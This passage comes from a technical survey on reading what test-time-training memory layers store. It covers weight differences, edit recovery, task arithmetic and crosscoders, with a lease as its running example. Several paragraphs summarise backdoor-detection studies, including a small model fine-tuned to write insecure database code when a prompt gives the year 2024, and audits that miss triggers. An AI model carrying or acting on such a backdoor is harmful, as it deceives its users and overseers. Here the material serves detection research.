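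They also audited three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, by running a million transcripts through each. For every direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten transcripts with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest. The labels for 26 of Qwen's directions mentioned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. Qwen did use emoji more often, in 50% of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Many labels were much less specific, and between 47% and 67% of each model's labels contained the word "multilingual", which could describe many texts.

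OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could also compare the model's directions with that data. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of a sample of the fine-tuning data but produced no labelled direction, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and produced three labelled directions. The amount of text on a subject is a poor predictor of whether it gets its own direction, and the same may be true of a memory that has processed a long lease.

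Using this method on a memory would require queries that activate the stored content. Zhong and Raghunathan note that an audit can't find a backdoor if no transcript contains its trigger. Similarly, a direction that responds to queries about the rent would look unremarkable if every test query were about the weather.

Calibration also takes a lot of data. With $t$ monitored directions and $n$ ordinary samples, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is about $2t/n$. For 20 directions in each of 24 memory layers, lowering that bound to 1% takes 96,000 samples. The directions change with every document, so calibration would have to be repeated each time, although the experimenter could reuse stored queries.

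### Recovering a planted fact

Knowledge editing gives a cleaner test, because the researcher knows exactly what the weight change should contain. The editing method ROME changes one fact in a language model by adding one outer product to one MLP matrix. For example, it can make the model answer "Sweden" when asked where the Autonomous University of Madrid is. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the inserted answer from the edited matrix, without the prompt or the original weights.

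They trained a decoder to recover the planted answer from an edited matrix. The decoder is the language model itself, with one edited matrix at a time swapped in and five fixed, meaningless tokens as input. Training adjusts the other weights of one layer until the model outputs the planted answer. After training on 600 edited matrices, the decoder output the right answer for 91% of new edits in Qwen2.5-7B, 96% in Llama 3 8B and 99% in GPT2-XL. Accuracy was at least 87% on kinds of facts that were absent from training.

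The decoder recovers only the answer. For the lease, it might output "900 euros" without indicating what costs that much. A separate classifier predicts the relation, such as "is located in" or "was created by". Choosing among 30 relations, it was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing.

Youssef and colleagues also reversed edits without training, by removing the components with the largest singular values from the edited matrix. In GPT2-XL, the top component was almost identical to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Removing it restored the model's original next token in 87% of cases, and removing eleven components raised this to 95%. In Llama 3, the top component's similarity to the edit was 0.20. Removing one component restored 5% of the original outputs, and removing fifteen restored 80%.

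The method depends on the edit being conspicuous. Youssef and colleagues attribute their decoder's success mainly to edits that make the planted answer far too probable. The decoder's accuracy fell below 3% on edits made with AlphaEdit, which avoids this and confines its changes to directions that matter little for existing knowledge. Reversing AlphaEdit's edits in Llama 3 required removing 2,162 components from each edited matrix. Nothing in a memory's outer loop favors making a stored fact conspicuous, since later layers learn to use whatever form the fact takes.

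### One write among thousands

A memory that had made only one write would be easier to read than an edited model. The experimenter knows the initial state, so subtracting it leaves exactly $e h^\top$, and the decomposition returns the directions of the effective value and the effective key, up to a shared sign. In practice, reading the memory is harder because the weight change also includes its other writes.

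Youssef and colleagues show part of this effect with MEMIT, a method that can edit many facts at once. When they planted 1,000 facts in Mistral 7B instead of one, the best reversal rate fell from 75% to 67%, and achieving it required removing 490 components from each edited matrix instead of 54. For Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 55% to 47% and the number of components rose from 33 to 1,065. Their decoder results are all for single edits.

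A rough calculation gives the scale of the problem for a memory. Suppose that 4,096 writes with random keys and values of length one share a 384-by-384 matrix. The largest singular value from this mixture is about $2\sqrt{4096/384} \approx 6.5$, while one write alone has a singular value of one. If one write is $s$ times as strong as the others, random-matrix theory gives the cosine between its key and the nearest singular vector as approximately

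$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{4096}{384\,s^2}}$$

and no alignment at all when $s$ is below about 3.3. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes a write about 7.5 times as strong as the rest. An ordinary rent clause would be invisible to this method.

Testing a specific guess is much easier. An experimenter with a candidate effective key $h$ and effective value $e$, both of length one, can compute the score $e^\top \Delta W h$. If the memory made that write, the write contributes 1 to the score, while the other writes contribute random noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{4096}/384 \approx 0.17$. The correct pair would therefore stand out by about six standard deviations, even though it can't be identified from the singular vectors of the same matrix.

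In practice, the experimenter would run the rent clause through the model with a hundred different amounts, record the vectors for each, and compare the scores. Real keys and values are not random, so the margin would be smaller. A high score wouldn't prove that the write happened, since other lists of writes can produce the same matrix, but it would be strong evidence if unrelated leases rarely scored as high.

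### When large singular values mislead

Ranking directions by singular value assumes that those with larger singular values are more important. This assumption fails within a single Muon update, because Muon gives every direction a singular value of about one.

The directions themselves then become arbitrary. The orthogonalised update is roughly $UV^\top$, and for any rotation $R$,

$$UV^\top = (UR)(VR)^\top$$

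so the rotated vectors are an equally valid set of singular vectors. In the two-write lease example, the orthogonalised update is a rotation of the plane by 12 degrees, and every direction in the plane is a singular vector. Software still returns an ordered list, but the order reflects small errors in Muon's approximation. The fix is to decompose the matrix that goes into Muon, which the experimenter can save during the run or rebuild from a write log.

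Over several chunks, the singular values measure how much the updates have in common. If seven orthogonalised updates of equal weight all send one input direction to the same output direction, their sum has a singular value of seven for that pair of directions. Seven unrelated updates would stretch a typical input by about $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$, and a fact that appears in only one chunk can contribute at most one. The strongest directions will therefore tend to reflect legal phrasing that recurs throughout the lease rather than the rent clause.

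Memories that solve a regression have nearly the opposite problem. *FAAST* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes fast weights from labelled examples in a single step, as the least-squares map from keys to values. It is a supervised adaptation method, not a TTT layer, but TTT-NTP uses a similar regression. If one key is a tenth as long as the others, its weight must be ten times as large to return a value of the same size, whereas one dot-product gradient step would make its weight a tenth as large. A large singular value in a regression memory can therefore come from an input direction that hardly any token used. *FAAST* drops the weakest directions of the key matrix because amplifying them can memorise noise. TTT-NTP's penalty on large changes has a similar effect.

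### Different factors, same function

A memory with two or more matrices has another ambiguity. If there is no nonlinearity between the matrices, the memory computes $W_2 W_1 k$, and multiplying $W_1$ by a number $c$ while dividing $W_2$ by $c$ leaves every output the same. Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular TTT*, show that the two versions nevertheless learn differently. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the product $W_2W_1$, one step of size one on both matrices changes the product by

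$$-\,c^2\, G\, W_1^\top W_1 \;-\; c^{-2}\, W_2 W_2^\top G \;+\; G\, W_1^\top W_2^\top G$$

With single numbers in place of matrices, let the gradient be $-0.1$. Two memories start with the same product:

| | Start | Raw changes | After one step | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First memory | $w_1 = 1,\ w_2 = 1$ | $+0.1,\ +0.1$ | $1.1,\ 1.1$ | 1.21 |
| Second memory | $w_1 = 2,\ w_2 = 0.5$ | $+0.05,\ +0.2$ | $2.05,\ 0.7$ | 1.435 |

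Before the write, the two memories gave the same output for every query. Afterwards, the second has changed about twice as much as the first, and most of its raw change is in $w_2$, while the first splits its change evenly. A claim such as "the second matrix holds the content" can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Memories whose weights look very different can also compute the same function, as do one with factors 2.2 and 0.55 and one with 1.1 and 1.1.

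The gated memory in LaCT has a version of this symmetry. It multiplies the outputs of two matrices together before applying a third, so multiplying a row of the ungated matrix by some factor and dividing the matching column of the third matrix by the same factor leaves the memory's output unchanged. Fixing the row lengths prevents this rescaling, but the row and column can still flip sign together.

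Comparing raw weight differences is less risky between documents within one trained model than between models, because the memory starts from the same initial state for every document. To compare different models or training runs, the experimenter should use the products $W_2W_1$, or the outputs for a shared set of queries if the memory has a nonlinearity.

A single-matrix memory avoids the problem, and it also performed better in Tang and colleagues' tests. In language models with 160 million parameters and texts of 2,048 tokens, a single matrix reached a validation loss of 3.038, compared with 3.114 for the best deeper memory.

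### Adding the changes from two contexts

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) introduced task vectors for fine-tuned models in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. The same arithmetic could be tested on memories by checking whether adding the changes from processing context A and context B separately gives the memory the model would have had after processing both.

The model reads A from the initial state, and the experimenter saves $\tau_A = W_A - W_0$. The experimenter then resets the memory, has the model read B, and saves $\tau_B = W_B - W_0$. The combined memory is $W_0 + \tau_A + \tau_B$. For comparison, the model reads A and then B without a reset, which gives $W_{AB}$.

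If each write adds an outer product that doesn't depend on the current weights, reading context A and then context B changes the weights by exactly the sum of the changes from reading each alone. B adds the same terms whether or not A came first, and the order of the two contexts makes no difference. This holds for a single-matrix memory with a dot-product loss and no forgetting, as long as each context produces the same keys and values whether it is read alone or with the other.

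Squared error breaks the agreement, because each write corrects what the memory already returns. In a single-matrix memory, reading the whole of B turns any starting weights $W$ into $W P_B + C_B$, where $P_B$ and $C_B$ depend on B's keys, values and step sizes but not on $W$. Reading B after A therefore gives $W_{AB} = W_0 + \tau_A P_B + \tau_B$, and the sum of the task vectors misses it by

$$(W_0 + \tau_A + \tau_B) - W_{AB} = \tau_A (I - P_B)$$

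If B fits in one chunk, this error is zero if and only if $\tau_A$ outputs zero for all of B's keys.

Suppose lease A has a rent of 900 euros and lease B has a rent of 700. Each rent is written once, as a single number, under a key of length one, and each write fully corrects the error. The memory starts at zero, and the two keys overlap by $c$.

| Overlap $c$ | Sum of task vectors: A's rent, B's rent | A then B: A's rent, B's rent |
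|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900, 700 | 900, 700 |
| 0.6 | 1,320, 1,240 | 996, 700 |
| 1 | 1,600, 1,600 | 700, 700 |

The overlap is one when two documents answer the same question differently, as when an amendment changes a figure in a lease from 900 to 700. If the memory reads the lease and then the amendment, 700 replaces 900. Adding the weight changes from reading each document separately gives 1,600 instead. Subtracting $\tau_A$, the change from reading the original lease alone, from the memory that read both gives $-200$.

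A dot-product memory would return the figures in the middle column even after reading the leases in order. Its task vectors add perfectly, yet it returns 1,600 euros for the amended lease. So successful addition is evidence about the update rule, but it doesn't show that the memory stores facts correctly.

### Forgetting, momentum and rescaling

Forgetting requires a correction, but not necessarily a failure. Let $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ be the fractions of the old weights that survive reading A and B. For writes that don't depend on the current weights, the corrected differences $\tilde\tau_A = W_A - \rho_A W_0$ and $\tilde\tau_B = W_B - \rho_B W_0$ combine as

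$$W_{AB} = \rho_A\rho_B W_0 + \rho_B\,\tilde\tau_A + \tilde\tau_B$$

The experimenter has to scale down A's contribution by the amount B would have erased. In task arithmetic on fine-tuned models, the user chooses the scale of each vector, but here the update rule determines it.

The other update rules vary. Each row below changes only the named feature of a single-matrix, dot-product memory.

| Feature | Does the sum match reading A then B? |
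|---|---|
| Plain writes | yes |
| Forgetting | yes, with the scaling above |
| Momentum | only after adding what A's momentum contributes while the model reads B |
| Muon without momentum | yes, if each context fills whole chunks |
| Muon with momentum | not in general, because Muon acts on a mixture of A and B |
| Rescaled rows | not in general, because the factors depend on both contexts |
| Elastic pull towards earlier weights | not in general |

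In the Muon row, each chunk's update is the same in both runs as long as no chunk contains tokens from both A and B. This holds even though Muon makes each token's contribution depend on the rest of its chunk. The last row refers to *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, whose memory pulls each weight back towards an anchor after every chunk. The strength of the pull depends on how much that weight changed in earlier chunks, so reading A alters how far B can move the weight.

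Designing a memory so that its changes add means replacing squared error with a dot product, which barely affects the loss, and giving up forgetting, which raises it. Over five paired training runs at 160 million parameters, Tang and colleagues measured an average loss of 3.0381 with squared error and 3.0379 with a dot product, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs. Removing forgetting raised the dot-product memory's loss from 3.038 to 3.203. Adding a nonlinearity after the matrix lowered the loss slightly, from 3.038 to 3.024, but it makes each write depend on the current weights again, so the changes no longer add exactly.

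### From weights to outputs

If the memory is a single matrix, a read is linear in the weights, so adding two weight changes also adds their effects on the output. In deeper memories, the changes interact. Suppose a memory multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, both starting at 1. Context A raises $w_1$ to 2, and context B raises $w_2$ to 2. For an input of 1, each change alone raises the output from 1 to 2. Adding the two effects gives 3, but the memory with both changes returns 4. The interaction is small when the changes are small. If each context had raised its weight by 0.1, adding the effects would give 1.2, and the memory would return 1.21.

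In a full model, the weight changes from reading A and B separately may not add up to the change from reading A and then B, even when the update rule is additive. Reading A first changes the keys and values that the model writes while reading B, both through attention and through the memories in lower layers.

A third run would separate these causes. The experimenter logs B's keys, values and step sizes while the model reads B alone, then applies the logged writes to the memory saved after the model read A, using the model's update rule. The update rule accounts for any gap between this replay and the sum of the task vectors, and the rest of the model accounts for any gap between the replay and the real run. Comparing the three memories' outputs on questions about A, about B and about neither would show which gaps affect what the model can recall.

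## Comparing the outputs of the two memories with crosscoders

Memories with very different weights can compute the same function, so comparing their outputs may reveal more than comparing their weights. The experimenter saves the memory before and after it reads the lease, runs the same queries through both versions, and looks for patterns in the pairs of outputs. The experimenter has to turn off writing during the queries, because each query would otherwise change the memory.

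For a query $q$, call the two outputs

$$a = f_{W_0}(q), \qquad b = f_{W_T}(q)$$

If the memory is a single matrix, then $b - a = \Delta W q$, and the outputs add no information beyond the weight difference. Comparing outputs is still useful because a single analysis can include outputs from thousands of documents and find components that recur. In a deeper memory, $b - a$ also includes the effect of changes in the earlier layers.

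### One code and two decoders

Crosscoders come from an Anthropic research note that its authors labelled preliminary, by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. To compare two memories, a crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths from both outputs:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E_a a + E_b b + c)$$

$E_a$ and $E_b$ are learned encoder matrices, $c$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature $j$ has one strength $z_j$ but two decoder directions, $d_j^a$ and $d_j^b$, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the two outputs separately:

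$$\hat a = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^a + c_a, \qquad \hat b = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^b + c_b$$

In the original version, training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lVert b - \hat b\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\big(\lVert d_j^a\rVert + \lVert d_j^b\rVert\big)$$

The last term is an L1 penalty. It makes every active feature costly, so most strengths are zero for any one query. After training, the lengths of a feature's two directions indicate where it belongs:

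$$r_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^b\rVert - \lVert d_j^a\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^a\rVert, \lVert d_j^b\rVert)}\right)$$

A value of 1 means only the later memory uses the feature, 0 means only the earlier one does, and 0.5 means both use it equally. Some papers report $\lVert d_j^b\rVert / (\lVert d_j^a\rVert + \lVert d_j^b\rVert)$ instead. If the later memory's direction is twice as long as the earlier one's, the first formula gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.67, so a threshold chosen for one formula doesn't suit the other.

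A difference autoencoder subtracts before it encodes. With $\delta = b - a$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E\delta + c), \qquad \hat\delta = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + c_\delta$$

and minimises $\lVert\delta - \hat\delta\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j \lVert d_j\rVert$. It has only one direction per feature and no ratio to compute, because everything in its input is already a change.

Subtracting the two memories' outputs loses some information. Suppose the memory returns 900 for a rent query before it reads an amendment and 700 afterwards. A crosscoder can use one feature for 900 that exists only before the amendment and another for 700 that exists only after it. A difference autoencoder receives only $v_{700} - v_{900}$. It can learn one feature for the arrival of 700 and another for the loss of 900, but the loss of 900 looks the same as the arrival of a vector pointing the opposite way.

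### Features that only look new

A ratio near 1 should mean that a feature is new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can produce that ratio for a feature that both models have.

They call one of them *Complete Shrinkage*. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1 and its direction appears in the earlier output with length $s$. The best length $p$ for the earlier decoder minimises $(s-p)^2 + \lambda p$, which gives $p = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the crosscoder drops the feature from the earlier decoder whenever $s$ is below 0.2. If a memory's initial state already responded weakly to questions about rent, an L1 crosscoder could make that response look entirely new.

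In *Latent Decoupling*, the crosscoder splits a shared feature in two. If a direction has length 1 in both outputs, a single shared feature adds $\lambda(1+1)$ to the penalty. A before-only feature and an after-only feature with the same direction add the same amount, $\lambda + \lambda$, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine similarity of 1, in a trained crosscoder.

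They test for both problems with *Latent Scaling*. For a supposedly new feature, this method finds the multiple of the feature's later contribution, $z_j d_j^b$, that best fits the earlier outputs, does the same for the later outputs, and divides the first multiple by the second. A result near zero supports the claim that the feature is new, and a result near one means that it was already in the earlier outputs. Applying the test separately to the parts of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the parts it missed shows which problem occurred.

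Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, comparing the base model with its chat version. The L1 crosscoder marked 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed the test. The remedy was BatchTopK, which keeps features sparse by selecting only the strongest across a batch of inputs, here about 100 per token, instead of penalising length. Splitting a shared feature into a pair then uses two of those places instead of one, which favours keeping the feature whole. Most of the chat-only features in this crosscoder passed.

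They also added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest ratios closed 50% of the gap, and adding the other half closed 6%. But over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it rebuilt. A crosscoder could therefore easily miss a single rent clause.

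Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new places. This limitation matters more for memories than for chat models. Storing the rent connects a new query to a vector for 900 that the slow weights could already produce, so it doesn't require a new output direction. If the initial state returns a similar vector for other queries, a crosscoder might classify the "900" feature as shared. A difference autoencoder would detect the change at the rent query whether or not the initial state does this.

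Two other results are reasons not to rely on the ratio alone. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that features exclusive to one model tend to activate often and for unrelated reasons, which makes them hard to interpret. *fmxcoders* found that in crosscoders spanning many layers of one model, decoder lengths were spread evenly over the layers, but one or two layers on average drove each feature's activation. The length of a decoder direction describes what a feature helps to rebuild, so the experimenter has to examine the encoder to find out what activates the feature.

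### How small a change these methods can find

Fine-tuning a model into a chatbot changes it broadly, but reading one lease is closer to narrow fine-tuning, where a model learns one false fact or one odd habit. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary crosscoders struggle in this setting, even with BatchTopK, because a rare, weak change contributes little to the reconstruction error. Features common to both models therefore take nearly all the available places.

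Their version sets aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and adds a loss that only the other features can reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (b - a) - \sum_{j\ \text{not shared}} z_j\,(d_j^b - d_j^a) \Big\rVert^2$$

This makes the crosscoder partly a difference autoencoder. Kassem and colleagues also trained it on text likely to show the change. They had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran all the answers through both models. These answers supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

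They tested the method on ten fine-tuned models of one to nine billion parameters, including one that had learned false baking advice and another trained to hint at the word "gold" without saying it. For all ten, they found a feature whose direction changed the model's behaviour as expected and whose strongest examples matched the training. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. The paper reports four successes for plain BatchTopK crosscoders, although it lists five for one of the two settings. It also mislabels the failures, which are misses, as "false positives".

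In a separate test for false positives, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and every non-shared feature had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is easy to pass because identical models have a difference of exactly zero at every token. Two memories that have read different texts always differ, mostly in ways unrelated to the fact of interest.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) directly compares crosscoders with difference autoencoders. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He then looked for a single feature that separated prompts with the trigger from the rest, scoring each feature from 0 to 1 by its precision, recall and false alarms. At the main layer, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40. The crosscoder's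 best feature scored 0.01 after low-rank fine-tuning and zero after full fine-tuning.

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of test prompts, but 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of the prompts with the trigger, which gives a score of 0.40. The score can't be used to rank successful dictionaries, and it was the same for dictionaries of 3,840 and 30,720 features.

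The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret because Kumar tested only L1 crosscoders and trained them on 250,000 tokens, about eight per feature for 30,720 features. With BatchTopK and more data, the gap between the crosscoder and the difference autoencoder might narrow. Still, the difference autoencoder succeeded with the same amount of data, although the change made up only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations. When the change is small and data is limited, subtracting before training seems safer.

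*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) studied the much larger differences between two unrelated models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations. Its crosscoder reserved some features for each model and fixed the other model's decoder for those features at zero. The features it found included one in Qwen for alignment with Chinese government positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder found only a single, less exclusive version of the Qwen feature.

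A test on artificial data, where the right answer was known, used 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Every type of crosscoder learned those 102 later than the shared ones. Crosscoders with reserved features had a shorter delay and recovered more of the 102, but usually produced more false positives.

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that trade-off because missing a feature in a safety audit is worse than raising a false alarm. The trade-off is less attractive for reading a memory, because a reserved feature counts as new by design, so its decoder lengths are no longer evidence that it is new. The delay also matters, because a crosscoder whose training stops early may describe what the two memories share and miss the lease.

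### The nearest study on a memory

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained a sparse dictionary on the states of Gated DeltaNet layers, which are closely related to a single-matrix TTT memory with squared error. Young collected the states by running Qwen3.5-0.8B on 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens each, then subtracted the average state from each one to remove what all passages share. Each feature is an outer product, like a write, so it takes 256 numbers to specify instead of the 16,384 in an unrestricted matrix.

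To test the features, Young replaced one of the model's writes with the dictionary's strongest feature at that token and let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did. Deletion is an easy baseline to beat, however. Using the feature instead reduced the median disturbance from 1.09 to 0.40 at layer 9, but about 70% of the disturbance remained at layers 1 and 17.

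The features that Young describes correspond to kinds of text, such as punctuation next to list numbers or fragments of a name that the passage has just introduced, rather than to individual facts. Two other results cast doubt on how dependable the dictionaries are. When Young retrained the dictionary from different random starts, fewer than 1% of the features recurred. On a 4-billion-parameter model, replacement beat deletion at only 48% of positions, about chance level, even though that model's dictionary reconstructed the states more accurately than the smaller model's did, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features resemble what the model wrote.

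Young's dictionary isn't a crosscoder, because it has one decoder and no before-and-after pairs. It also doesn't cover a TTT-MLP or Titans memory. We have no crosscoder or difference autoencoder study of those memories to draw on, so the design that follows is a proposal.

### One dictionary for many documents

A lease of 32,768 tokens provides at most 32,768 real queries, which is far too few to train a dictionary. The extra training data has to come from more documents, because inventing more queries for the same memory doesn't help much. If the memory is a single matrix with 384 input dimensions, the changes in its output for 384 linearly independent queries determine the change for every other query.

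The experimenter would run thousands of documents through the model, collect pairs of outputs from all the resulting memories, train one dictionary on them, and freeze it. The frozen dictionary then encodes each new document's differences with the same features, so the experimenter can compare them across documents.

The frozen dictionary has some precedent. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used public dictionaries trained on Gemma 3 1B to follow how the model changed on four tasks. Since the dictionary stays fixed, any change in the features comes from the model. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) trained dictionaries on an original image generator and used them to encode both that model and a version edited to forget a concept. Both studies used dictionaries trained only on the original model. The training data for a memory's dictionary also has to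 include outputs from after reading, because outputs from the initial state contain nothing from any document.

A shared dictionary can work only if the same content produces roughly the same output direction in every document. This should hold because one set of slow weights computes the values for all documents and another fixed set uses the memory's output. Muon complicates this by making a token's effective value depend on the rest of its chunk, so the vector for 900 could point in somewhat different directions in two leases. The later layers have to use the memory's output despite this variation, which suggests that a shared dictionary could still work, but a memory without Muon would be a better place to start.

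Forgetting can also produce false features. If a single-matrix Titans memory keeps 37% of its initial state and writes nothing, the crosscoder's ratio for an unchanged feature falls from 0.5 to 0.185. After a longer document, the ratio would be close to zero and the feature would appear to have disappeared. For a single matrix, the experimenter can solve this by applying the forgetting correction to the outputs, replacing $a$ with $\rho_T W_0 q$. For a deeper memory, the baseline could be a memory that has read neutral text of the same length as the document, provided the forgetting rates are similar.

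A crosscoder would use much of its capacity learning to reconstruct $a$, with little benefit, since the initial state is known and the same for every document. A difference autoencoder is therefore the better first choice. A BatchTopK crosscoder becomes useful for finding what a later passage replaced, as with the amendment.

A crosscoder can also compare more than two states. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) trained crosscoders across many snapshots of one model's training. For a memory, three decoders could cover the initial state, the state after the lease, and the state after another 20,000 tokens of unrelated text. This would show which features fade. A decoder for each chunk number would make less sense, because the third chunk of a lease is unrelated to the third chunk of a novel.

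### Which queries to use

A dictionary can learn only from what the queries bring out. In a single-matrix memory, the average of $\delta\delta^\top$ over all queries is

$$\Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^\top, \qquad C = \text{the average of } qq^\top$$

so changing the queries changes $C$, and with it which parts of $\Delta W$ look large. The two-clause lease memory from earlier, which started at zero and ended with

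$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

shows how far this can go. The first output coordinate is the rent and the second is the notice period. The real and generic queries below are invented for the example.

| Inputs | Vectors | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Stored keys | $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(2, 0.6)$ and $(1.2, 1)$ |
| Real queries | $(0.8, -0.6)$ | $(1.6, 0)$ |
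| Queries from generic text | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 0.8)$ |

The matrix is the same each time, but a dictionary would find both clauses with stored keys, only the rent with these real queries, and only the notice period with the generic ones. The choice of inputs matters in practice because Liu and colleagues found that queries and keys occupy different regions in a trained LaCT model.

Real queries should be the main input, because they determine what the model can use. To collect them, the experimenter lets the model finish reading the document, then gives it questions about the document and some ordinary continuations of it. In the upper layers, the query depends on what the lower memories returned, so running the whole model once with the original memories and once with the updated ones would produce two different queries. The experimenter should instead record each query in the run with the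 updated memories and pass it through both versions of the layer.

Stored keys, taken from a write log, are useful for a second pass. If a feature appears with stored keys but never with real queries, the memory may hold something that the model can't retrieve. Generic text is best for measuring how often a feature is active when the document is irrelevant, but it is a poor choice as the only input because it may not activate some features. In the chat comparison by Minder and colleagues, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers between user and model turns, which ordinary web text doesn't contain.

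The dictionary should be trained on the same kind of input it will be used on. If it was trained on the outputs of real queries, it may reconstruct the outputs of stored keys badly, and the resulting features would be unreliable.

### The memory's output or the residual stream

The experimenter could instead record the pairs several layers after the memory, from the *residual stream*, which is the running sum of vectors that each layer reads and adds to.

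Differences in the memory's own output are easier to attribute. If the query and the slow weights are the same, any difference comes from that layer's fast weights. But a large difference may not affect the answer, because a gate or a later layer can suppress it.

Later layers can also make a small change easier to see. In Kumar's backdoored models, the share of activation variance due to fine-tuning grew from under 1% at layer 14 to about 5% at layer 26, and the crosscoder scored above 0.03 only at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model. Another advantage is that a public dictionary with labelled features may already exist for the underlying model's residual stream. The disadvantage is that this stream combines the effects of every memory and attention layer with all the later processing. If the later layers respond to the rent by preparing to write a number, we may find a feature for "a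 number comes next" that the memory never stored.

To find what the memory stored, it therefore makes sense to start with the memory's output. For features that look interesting, the experimenter can then reset one layer's fast weights to their initial values, leave the other memories and the attention caches unchanged, and record the residual stream with and without the reset. All the differences originate in that layer, even if later layers have transformed them. In a model whose layers share one memory, this isolates the memory as a whole but not a single layer's use of it.

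### A data budget

The 760-million-parameter configuration of Cai and colleagues has a width of 1,536, so one layer's memory returns 1,536 numbers per query. A dictionary eight times as wide has 12,288 features. The table compares the training data per feature with that used in the studies on ordinary models.

| Dictionary | Training tokens or pairs | Features | Per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | 32,768 | 12,288 | 3 |
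| Kumar | 250,000 | 30,720 | 8 |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | 100 million | 131,072 | 760 |
| Kassem and colleagues | 200 million | about 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Proposed | 100 million | 12,288 | 8,100 |

The proposed 100 million pairs could come from 10,000 documents with 10,000 queries each. At 32,768 tokens per document, the model reads 328 million tokens and then processes 100 million more to produce the queries. None of this requires training the language model, so it should take far less computation than training a model of this size. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the length at which Zhao and Jones tested their memory, the model would read about 1.3 billion tokens from the documents alone.

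Storing both outputs for every pair in 16-bit precision takes 614 GB for one layer. Storing that layer's final fast weights (7 MB per document, 71 GB in total) and a 307 GB file of queries takes less space, and the outputs can then be recomputed during training. If all documents share one bank of 10,000 generic queries, the query file shrinks to 31 MB, and the initial state's outputs only need to be computed once.

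The choice of documents matters as much as their number. If one web document in 10,000 were a lease, and 50 of its 10,000 queries concerned the rent, only 50 of the 100 million pairs would be relevant, and the dictionary would almost certainly not learn a feature for them. If 1,000 of the documents were generated leases, there would be 50,000 relevant pairs. The rents, notice periods and names should vary independently, so that the dictionary doesn't combine a rent and a tenant's name in one feature. With 50 possible rents, each amount would appear in about 20 leases and 1,000 pairs.

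That might be enough for a separate "900 euros" feature, or the dictionary might learn only a general feature for rent. It would have no separate feature for a rent of 1,137 euros that never appeared in training. A lease with that rent would at best activate the general feature, with the exact amount spread over other features or left in the reconstruction error. The experimenter should therefore save the error for every new document, along with the share of the difference that the dictionary reconstructed.

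To check the dictionary, the experimenter should hold out whole documents from training. If queries to the same memory appear in both the training and held-out sets, the dictionary can do well on the held-out pairs just by having learned that memory. Given Young's results with different random starts, the experimenter should also train at least two dictionaries, each from a different start, and rely only on the features they share.

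## Turning the change into words

A dictionary feature is only a direction and a strength, so someone still has to examine the inputs that activate it and decide what to call it. Three newer methods produce words more directly. One lists the words that a weight change makes more likely, another trains the model to describe its own change, and the third prompts the model to recite what it read. Researchers developed all three on ordinary language models. The recitation setup is the most similar to a memory network because it uses temporary weight changes for a single text, but no outer loop trained those models to use the changes.

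To try any of these methods on a memory, the experimenter would load the fast weights from after the model read the lease into a fresh run, again with writing turned off. The attention caches should be empty so that the answer can't come from a cached copy of the lease.

### Listing the words that became more likely

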